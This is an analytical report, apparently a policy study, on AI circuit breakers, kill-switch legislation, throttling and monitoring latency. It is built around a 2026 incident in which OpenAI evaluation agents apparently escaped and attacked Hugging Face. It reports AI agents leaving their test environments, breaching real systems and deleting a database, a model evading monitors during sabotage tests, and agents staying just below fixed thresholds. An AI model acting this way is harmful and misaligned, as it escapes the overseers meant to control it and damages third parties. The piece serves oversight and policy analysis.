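An automatic default could matter because four of the events fell on weekends: the alert of 27 June, the outage of 4 July, the start of the intrusion on 11 July and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI has not said that weekend staffing slowed its response, and on-call staff did answer in June. Hugging Face noted that the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it now wants serious alerts to reach a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

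Thirty minutes is little time to understand a system like this. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly five working weeks to read them all. In half an hour they could read 180, while the agents would post about 280 more. METR's investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also places several layers of automated review before the human response, so responders need not start from the raw record. A default pause relieves some of the time pressure too, because the agents are no longer running while people catch up.

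False alarms are the main drawback. If monitors check 20,000 runs a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, staff would face 20 false alarms a day and could spend ten hours on them. They might start dismissing alerts too readily, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through warnings. Pausing a flagged run does little harm if the alarm is false, because the run can resume with little lost. Automatic termination wastes more work when the alert is false, so it needs either a more accurate monitor or a more serious threat to justify it.

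OpenAI has also extended pausing to its customers' tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its next model, the monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent. The user may then have to review the action before the task continues. When a program uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead, because there may be no user watching. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including agents' longer tasks.

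### Whether the new monitoring would have been in time

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A page exactly one day before the breach would have arrived about 52 hours after the agents reached the internet. If responders had paused the run within 30 minutes of that page, they would have stopped it more than 23 hours before the breach.

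OpenAI made the estimate by running the monitoring on records of an incident whose outcome it already knew. For this retrospective review, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI does not say how far the estimate depends on those improvements, but a monitor adjusted to one incident will usually do better on that incident than on the next. METR did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's remedies were outside the scope of its investigation. Paging someone also only gives them a chance to respond, as the alert of 27 June showed.

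Still, there is good reason to think the new arrangement would have done better. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, but it had not run them on these evaluations. AINews describes an earlier version, for OpenAI's internal coding agents, that rated each session within 30 minutes of its end, so the company could have detected trouble fairly quickly if it had been monitoring the evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also concludes that the monitoring was inadequate, since OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

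OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, use tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations. For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring for any use of tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, which may help explain why it had not monitored everything before.

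Detection could become harder again as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors, and a 30-minute deadline has no effect on activity that no monitor has flagged.

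## Proposed circuit breakers for AI systems

In July 2026, only OpenAI could stop the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI's new rules for pausing cover only its own models. Other proposals would put a circuit breaker outside any single company, either in infrastructure that many agents share or under a government's control.

### A breaker for a market of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a breaker for shared infrastructure. They expect agents to delegate more and more work to one another. For example, an agent writing a financial report might have other agents find company filings, extract the figures and analyse them. A large network of agents could then develop abilities that none of its members has, perhaps before anyone noticed. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade these services in a controlled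 market, with monitored gateways to the internet and the real financial system.

They describe three mechanisms that would slow or stop activity in that market.

| Mechanism | What could trigger it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents building new tools unusually fast | Raise transaction costs or limit requests for the fastest agents or parts of the market, up to a pause on all non-essential activity |
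| Capability limit | One group dominating computing power, an agent creating many others, or a sudden jump in test scores | Quarantine the agents and impose strict quotas |
| Emergency reconfiguration | An emergency | Disable risky tools, such as those for self-modification, or slow all interaction between agents |

Raising transaction costs would mostly affect agents that make many low-value transactions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 offers a minute and pays a hundredth of a cent for each, or $1 a minute. If the fee rises to one cent, it pays $100 a minute, while an agent making ten valuable trades pays only 10 cents. But a fee, unlike a request limit, depends on the agent's judgment, and a faulty agent may not respond to prices at all. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour would probably have paid the higher fee and carried on.

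Unlike the 15-minute halts on US stock exchanges, this halt would end only after an investigation. The breaker would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full activity could resume once the analysts had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This avoids restarting a market while the fault is still there. But the pause has no maximum length, so an anomaly that nobody can explain might keep the market closed for weeks.

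Stopping an agent is also harder when it has delegated work. If an agent has passed tasks to 20 others, halting that agent alone leaves the rest running, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to keep track of every delegated task. They also call for procedures to resume work safely after an unwarranted halt. Otherwise, an agent interrupted halfway through a set of payments might start over and pay some people twice.

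Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want thresholds that change and that agents can't see. Suppose a market halts at 5,000 transactions a minute and a group of agents keeps the rate at 4,900. If the operators instead picked a new threshold at random each day, anywhere between 3,000 and 7,000, the probability that the group would trip the breaker on a given day is

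(4,900 − 3,000) / (7,000 − 3,000) ≈ 48%

The group would have to stay below 3,000 to be sure of avoiding a halt. Secret thresholds might also weaken the magnet effect, since agents would find it harder to rush their work through before a halt. But honest operators whose agents kept tripping the breaker would not know what to change.

The idea comes from stock markets. Tomašev and colleagues cite Sifat and Mohamad's work on trading halts but report no test of a breaker for agents, and they acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development. The market evidence is a weak substitute for a test because it is mixed even for stocks, where exchanges can set thresholds using decades of index prices. Nobody yet knows how quickly a healthy network of agents builds new tools, so a dangerous rate would be hard to recognize. A breaker based on totals would also have missed the single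 call that deleted PocketOS's database.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the US government an emergency brake. They cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the bill, but Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

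The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The bill exempts companies that offer systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It also appears to leave out systems that a company uses only internally.

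The bill does not exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would cover a company that hosted such a model for others and met the cost and revenue tests. But a shutdown order to a developer would not stop copies running on other people's computers, because the developer cannot turn them off. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make their models' weights available.

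The Secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue rules. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. It could include these measures:

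- throttling the system's inference rate (how fast it produces output), users' access to it or the computing power allocated to it
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it or shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) states that developers would have to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, but the bill itself only requires the Secretary to consider throttling when writing the rules. The actions it lists for emergency orders are all stops or suspensions. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably order a company to slow a system down, but the company might not have built the means to do it.

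An emergency order requires the Secretary to find, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended behaviour by an AI system counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Three other kinds of incident count even if they cause no damage: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

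None of this applies to red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were undergoing an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, while OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. Since the sponsors present the bill as a response to this incident, they should clarify in the text whether the exemption covers it.

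A company that breaks the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The $20 million penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

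### Why the Act is not an automatic breaker

A US stock exchange automatically stops trading a fraction of a second after the index crosses a threshold. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, when damage reaches $100 million, somebody has to discover it, add it up and attribute it to an AI system. The Secretary then has to consult two other officials, make a finding and choose a proportionate action, which the company has to carry out.

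Each step delays the response, and the bill sets few deadlines. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but officials would often depend on the company to tell them. The Hugging Face intrusion was over within days, so a company could report a similar attack more than a week after it ended and still meet the deadline.

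The damage threshold is also slow to reach. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate an AI system would take ten minutes to cause $100 million in damage. An order issued then could prevent further losses only if the system was still running. The emergency power therefore better suits a problem that lasts for days or might recur, such as a widely used model that attackers have learned to exploit.

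The graduated framework could include true circuit breakers, though the bill leaves the choice of measures, triggers and thresholds to later rules. For instance, the Secretary could require a company to halve a model's inference rate automatically when a monitor detected an attempt to disable its controls. European rules already require a comparable automatic shut-off in trading systems.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

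The Kill Switch Act deals with AI systems already in use, while the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also let the government limit how quickly companies develop new ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop the most advanced ("frontier") models.

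A limit on inputs is easier to enforce because a company knows how much computing power it plans to use before training begins. It can't be sure how capable a model will be until the model exists. But an input limit restrains capabilities only loosely, because training methods improve:

growth in effective computing power = growth in computing power × growth in efficiency

If the rules let computing power double in a year and better methods make each unit three times as productive, effective computing power grows sixfold. CAISI would have to keep tightening the limit to hold growth steady. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but needs a reliable test, and a company near its limit would have an incentive to score low.

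The draft would also let CAISI require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. A capability that doubled every six months would grow eightfold in that time.

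Anthropic has adopted a simpler throttle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes this commitment from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

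The wait matters most if development becomes very fast. If a company trains a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait adds at most two weeks to each cycle, and probably less, because older models can continue the research. But if each model had to help build the next, the wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year (365 / 14), however quickly the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six. Unlike IEX's 350-microsecond delay, even the 14-day wait gives people time to study each new model.

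*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objects that "no one knows" what limits on the pace of AI development would mean in practice. The SAFE AI draft partly answers this objection by naming quantities to limit, but somebody would still have to choose the tests and the numbers.

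### Thresholds and false alarms

Lieu argues that the government needs defined thresholds and milder options because it currently has to improvise. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, after officials judged the models' protections against cyberattacks inadequate. Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" that left no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

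Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill with different thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

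| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred, such as 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model poses a serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington, D.C. |

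The numbers in the Kill Switch Act are lower, but they refer to harm that has already happened. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could act before anyone was hurt if it could show that a disaster was imminent. Showing this may be difficult with a new model, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to block a dangerous model's release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's condition also concerns future harm and doesn't depend on a number of deaths.

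The Kill Switch Act's other triggers could produce many false alarms. If a company's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and one task in a million involves an agent hiding a mistake from a monitor, a literal reading of the bill would require the company to report ten covered incidents a day. The Secretary would not have to order anything, and any action would have to be proportionate. But so many trivial reports could bury a serious one, as happened with the warnings at Citigroup.

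### Disruption and restarting

Supporters expect good circuit breakers to help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who argues that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers' trust. That may be true of a company's own controls, but a switch that somebody else can use without warning may not reassure customers whose business depends on the model.

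Even throttling can cause serious disruption. If a hospital's booking system sends a model 1,000 requests a minute and an order cuts its allowance to 600, the queue grows by 400 requests a minute. After an hour, 24,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and its suggested framework includes moving dependent services to backups. Those backups must have enough capacity for all the services that need them at once. Customers may also move to a competitor's model and overload it, or continue the same dangerous task there, just as traders blocked in one market move to another.

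The Kill Switch Act doesn't specify how an emergency order ends. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Neither process sets a test for when a repaired system may restart. The bill could require the Secretary to lift or renew an order after a fixed period and give reasons, so that a shutdown couldn't continue without a decision.

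The company could decide faster, and its engineers would usually understand the fault best, but it loses money every hour the system is off. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene. They also warn that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. For example, whoever controlled a market-wide breaker could halt a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure.

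## When slowing a system reduces the damage

The AI Kill Switch Act suggests throttling as a milder option than shutting an AI system down. A throttled system does less harm each minute, but it may run longer before anyone notices a problem, so whether the total harm falls depends on how people detect the problem.

### Rate, harm and delay

If a faulty system acts at a steady rate, the damage is

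damage before the stop = actions per second × average harm per action × (detection latency + response latency)

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If its program had sent orders half as fast and staff had still taken 45 minutes to stop it, the firm would have lost about half as much.

The calculation is that simple only if the latencies stay the same when the rate changes. A lower rate sometimes slows detection, which can cancel the benefit.

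### Detection that depends on the clock

Detection is clock-bound if its timing doesn't depend on how fast the system acts. Suppose a system's actions normally fail 0.1% of the time, until a fault doubles the rate to 0.2%. An engineer reads the logs every eight hours, and the fault begins just after a reading.

At 100 actions a second, the system performs 2.88 million actions before the next reading, and the fault causes about 2,880 extra failures. At one action a second, it causes about 29. Slowing the system by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by the same factor. The engineer would probably still notice the fault at the lower speed, because the log would contain about 58 failures instead of the usual 29.

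Real reviews can be irregular. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recounts Anthropic's search of 141,006 test sessions for cases in which its models had reached real systems. The company disclosed three incidents in July 2026. It disclosed a fourth, from January, only in September, because the first search had left out some sessions. Running the tests more slowly would not have changed when the fourth incident was discovered, but fewer tests would have run in the meantime, so fewer could have gone wrong.

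### Detection that depends on evidence

Detection is evidence-bound if it comes after a certain number of actions, however long they take. This would be the case if a program, instead of an engineer, tested the failure rate as soon as it had enough data. The number of actions it needs to tell a failure rate of p₁ from a known normal rate of p₀ is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

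The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of flagging a healthy system, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of catching a faulty one. If the failure rate is normally 0.1% and the fault raises it to 0.2%, n is about 8,000 actions. Over that many actions, a faulty system fails about 16 times instead of the usual eight, so the fault causes about eight extra failures by the time the test can detect it.

At 100 actions a second, the program completes its 8,000 actions in 80 seconds, while at one action a second it takes more than two hours. The fault causes eight extra failures either way, so the throttle only delays the harm.

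This also limits how much a throttle can help the engineer who reads logs every eight hours. If the system acts less than once every 3.6 seconds, each log contains fewer than 8,000 actions. At one action a minute, a typical log would show one failure or none, with or without the fault, and the engineer would need more than five days of logs to be reasonably sure. Slowing the system reduces the number of extra failures from 2,880 to 29 and then to about eight, but no further.

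Response latency is usually clock-bound even when detection is not, because somebody has to read the alert and act. The total is then

extra failures = 8 + 0.001 × actions per second × seconds to respond

If people take 30 minutes to respond, the fault causes 188 extra failures at 100 actions a second and about ten at one action a second. So a throttle can prevent most of the harm even if people are slow to respond.

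The rate limit doesn't have to apply from the start, though. If the system runs at full speed until the alarm and then slows to one action a second, the total is also about ten, and the alarm comes after 80 seconds instead of two hours. A complete stop would prevent slightly more harm but would be more disruptive whenever the alarm was false.

### Testing continuously

Many companies wait a fixed time before testing the data from a new release, so they detect problems late when there is enough evidence sooner. A sequential test checks the data as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a set limit.

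*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two faulty releases that Netflix caught with sequential testing. One made videos slower to start, and the test detected it after about 65 seconds. The other stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Sequential testing therefore cut users' exposure time by factors of at least 27 and 160, without slowing anything down.

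Engineers had tried to get the same speed by repeating the old test, but each repetition added another chance of a false alarm. The two examples also involved plenty of data. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer for a rarely used device, which produces data slowly. A throttle would also lengthen the test by slowing the flow of data.

One common sequential test keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In the example above, each failure would add 0.69 to the score and each success would subtract 0.001, with a minimum of zero. Over 1,000 actions, a healthy system fails about once, which tends to lower the score by 0.3, while a faulty one fails about twice, which tends to raise it by 0.4.

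The average rise per action after the fault begins is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how different the faulty system's results are from normal ones. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), it determines the trade-off between quick detection and few false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the lower limit that applies to any detector when false alarms are rare:

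fewest observations needed ≈ ln(observations between false alarms) / divergence

The divergence here is about 0.00039 per action. If staff accept one false alarm per million actions, detection takes at least 36,000 actions, during which about 36 extra failures occur. The earlier calculation gave eight because that test ran once, with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm.

When detection is limited by evidence, it requires a certain number of observations however long they take, so a throttle mostly postpones it. Throttling still helps a little because staff care about false alarms per week, not per action. One false alarm every 12 days is one per million actions at the slow speed and one per 100 million at the fast speed. The fast system therefore needs a stricter threshold, so detection takes 48,000 actions and allows 48 extra failures. Slowing the system a hundredfold reduces the harm by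 only a quarter.

### Getting more from the same evidence

When detection is limited by the available evidence, better measurement can help more than a throttle. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks that every software change at Meta must pass. It found that measuring the right group of machines sped up detection more than anything else.

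For example, if the fault doubles failures only on one type of phone, which accounts for 10% of actions, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. By the earlier formula, detecting that change takes about 640,000 actions, during which the fault causes 64 extra failures. A test on that type of phone alone needs 8,000 actions, during which the fault causes eight.

Very small canary groups provide too little evidence for some checks, so Meta lets engineers skip those checks. Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% by improving its checks over a year.

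AI agents can be hard to monitor in this way because a long task may provide only one observation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) runs two sequential monitors on 48 recorded sequences from AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. One monitor looked for a rise in the rate of bad outcomes from an assumed normal level of 5% to 50%. It flagged 31 sequences after an average of 2.68 tasks, and the other 17 ended after four tasks without an alarm. One bad task was not enough to trigger it, so an agent that could do serious harm in a single task would have had at least one chance to do so.

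Smaller increases in the failure rate are a bigger problem. With these settings, an agent's score tends to fall unless more than about 22% of its tasks go wrong, so an agent that failed four times as often as normal might never trigger the monitor. The extra harm would then keep growing with every task. Since no alarm would stop the agent even at full speed, a throttle would reduce the extra harm over any given period in proportion to the slowdown.

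### Detection times in practice

People still find many faults before automated monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that customers or engineers reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to fix. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap.

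Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Automatic alerts caught about 74% of them before customers reported them, but a quarter of the April incidents lasted more than about 32 hours from start to fix, and a quarter of the May incidents lasted more than 49 hours. The study lists low traffic among the causes of late detection, as one would expect if the speed of detection depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, but low traffic appears to have been the main cause of only one incident.

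Security breaches last much longer. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says the company's annual study covered 602 organisations that had suffered one. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, so detection took about three-quarters of the total. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median of 14 days to detect an intruder, up from 11 a year earlier. The two reports cover different sets of cases, and a few very long breaches can raise an average without changing the median.

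A cap on outgoing data might limit how much an intruder can steal. An intruder who copies 10 gigabytes a day for 247 days takes 2,470 gigabytes, and a cap of one gigabyte a day would reduce that to 247. But this assumes that the company would discover the intruder on day 247 with or without the cap. If unusually heavy traffic would have alerted the company, the cap could delay the discovery. Mandiant describes espionage groups that already avoid detection by using equipment nobody monitors.

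### Harm that compounds

Slowing a system helps most when harm produces more harm, as when each computer infected by a worm goes on to infect others. The damage then grows by a factor of

2^(total latency / doubling time)

If a worm doubles the number of infected computers every hour and people take six hours to stop it, the number grows 64-fold. At half the speed, the number doubles every two hours and grows only eightfold, so the damage is an eighth as large. If people took 12 hours to stop the worm, halving its speed would cut the damage to a sixty-fourth.

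The benefit is smaller if detection depends on the amount of evidence rather than on elapsed time. If an alarm goes off when 1,000 computers are infected, slowing the worm reduces only the infections that happen after the alarm. If infections double every hour at full speed and the response takes two hours, the total reaches 4,000 at full speed and 2,000 at half speed.

Slowing also achieves little if the worm runs out of targets before anyone can respond. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates the time a well-designed worm needs to reach most of its targets as

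time to spread ≈ ln(number of vulnerable computers) / infections per hour by each infected computer

At an initial rate of 1.8 new infections an hour per infected computer, the Code Red worm takes about seven hours to spread from one computer to half of the 360,000 vulnerable ones. Halving the infection rate gives defenders 14 hours, which is no help if they need three days to distribute a repair.

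A strict limit on new connections might slow a computer worm enough to contain it. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues note in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that the Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while computers normally contact about one new web server a second or fewer. A limit of one a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so an outbreak that took a day would take more than a year. That would leave plenty of time to repair the vulnerable machines, and ordinary users would hardly notice the limit. This works only because the worm contacts new machines so much faster than normal software does, whereas an AI agent doing harm may act at much the same speed as one doing useful work.

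The throttle must also run on most of the machines. In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) released Nimda on a test network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Putting throttles on half the computers did not slow it. With throttles on three-quarters, it infected only about half the network in the same time. With throttles on every computer, it could not spread.

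### Alarms triggered by volume

A throttle can increase the damage if it keeps activity below the level that would trigger an alarm. For example, a company might set an alarm to go off at 50 failed logins a minute. A faulty agent that makes 60 failed attempts a minute triggers it within a minute, and if staff stop the agent half an hour later, it has made about 1,860 attempts. A throttle of 40 attempts a minute cuts the rate by a third, but it also keeps the alarm from going off. If nobody notices until someone reviews the logs a week later, the agent makes more than 400,000 attempts, over 200 times as many as without the throttle.

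Throttling a worm reduces network traffic, which Balthrop and colleagues count as a benefit because overloaded equipment is "often the primary symptom of an attack". But preventing the overload can also remove a warning, like the outage that alerted OpenAI's responders in July 2026.

The virus throttle avoids this problem by counting a program's attempts as well as its successes. A computer can freely contact the five machines it contacted most recently, but only one new machine a second. Further attempts wait in a queue. Once 100 are waiting, the throttle treats this as a sign of infection and blocks all new connections.

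Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle with a harmless imitation worm. When the worm made 20 connection attempts a second, the throttle blocked it after 5.44 seconds, and at 100 a second, after 0.91 seconds. In both tests the worm had made roughly 100 attempts by then, so the speed of detection depends on how quickly evidence arrives. The throttle doesn't delay that evidence, because it counts the attempts it is holding back. Only five connections got out in the first test and one in the second.

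A worm that made less than one new connection a second would never fill the queue. The throttle would not slow it either, so somebody would have to detect it some other way.

### Single irreversible acts

The number of actions per second makes no difference when one action does all the damage, as in the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. A delay can prevent such damage only if it comes before the action takes effect and

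delay > detection latency + response latency

with both latencies counted from the moment the system requests the action.

An AI system may recognise its own mistake too late. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model was undergoing security tests when it entered the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice by using passwords or keys it found in public. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases. Raftari points out that it did so only after gaining access, so stopping afterwards cannot replace a check before the attempt.

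*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the share of unsafe actions that monitoring stops before they have any external effect, as well as the time taken to detect and contain them. The share stopped in advance is more useful for irreversible actions, because a company that detects every deletion within a second after it happens still hasn't prevented any of them.

A throttle makes rare disasters less frequent. If an agent destroys something important once in a million tasks and performs 10,000 tasks a day, it will do so about every 100 days. If it is limited to 1,000 tasks a day, it will do so about every 1,000 days. But the agent also does a tenth of the work, and the risk per task is unchanged. The longer interval is valuable mainly if somebody uses it to find and fix the fault.

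### Harm that appears late

Some harm becomes visible only after a fixed delay, such as a side effect that appears 60 days after a patient starts a drug. If doctors then need results from 300 patients to recognise the pattern,

patients treated before detection = patients per day × 60 + 300

At 100 new patients a day, 6,300 people start the drug before doctors recognise the problem. At ten a day, 900 do. The slower rollout cuts the clock-bound part of the total from 6,000 to 600 but leaves the evidence-bound part at 300. Fewer people are harmed, but detection takes 90 days instead of 63, so the first patients wait longer for a warning.

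Some faults appear after a certain number of actions rather than a certain amount of time, and slowing the system only postpones them. If a memory fault crashes a server after a million requests, halving the traffic doubles the time to the crash, but the server still crashes after a million requests. KL and colleagues report that some faults at Meta become visible only after hours of accumulated traffic. A small canary may never receive enough traffic to reveal them.

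### The earlier cases by type of harm

The table applies these distinctions to cases from markets, software, payments and AI agents. The last column is a judgment about what a lower rate alone would have done.

| Case | Type of harm | What limited how long it lasted | Would a lower rate have reduced the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Steady | Time staff took to stop the program | Yes, roughly in proportion |
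| Forced payments through Pix | Steady | How long kidnappers held the victim | Yes, if they did not hold the victim for longer |
| Accounting agent's $50,000 bill | Steady | Not publicly known | Yes, if the loop had ended at the same time |
| Software fault in one request in 10,000 | Steady | Number of failures needed to notice it | Mostly no, only postponed |
| Automatic selling in the 1987 crash | Compounding | Arrival of buyers | Possibly, if buyers had used the time |
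| PocketOS database | Single irreversible act | Nothing, since one command did the damage | No |
| Script that deleted 48,218 files | Burst of irreversible acts | The script finished in 103 seconds | Only at a very low rate |
| AI-issued acne prescriptions | Possibly late | Time for treatment to take effect | Yes, fewer patients would be exposed |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Mixed | Security staff at Hugging Face, then at OpenAI | Unclear, since less activity might also have attracted less attention |

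A modest throttle on the deletion script would have been almost useless, because halving its speed would have given the developer less than two extra minutes to notice. At one file a second, the script would have needed more than 13 hours to delete 48,218 files, and the developer could probably have saved most of them.

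## Splitting activity across identities to stay under a cap

How much protection a per-entity cap gives depends on how many accounts or other identities one actor can obtain. If the cap is k and the actor has N identities, then

total permitted = N × k

An API that limits each account to 1,000 requests a day allows 50,000 to someone with 50 accounts. Brazil's nighttime limit on Pix transfers has the same weakness.

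Splitting is worthwhile when

value of one request × k × days the identity lasts > cost of one more identity

Suppose a provider caps each account at 1,000 requests a day, and each request is worth a cent to the actor. An account costs $5 to set up and lasts 20 days before the provider closes it, so it yields $200 of requests. To make splitting unprofitable, the provider could raise the cost of an account 40-fold, close fake accounts within half a day, or cut the cap to 25 requests a day. Cutting the cap would hurt ordinary customers most, because they have only one account each.

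### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

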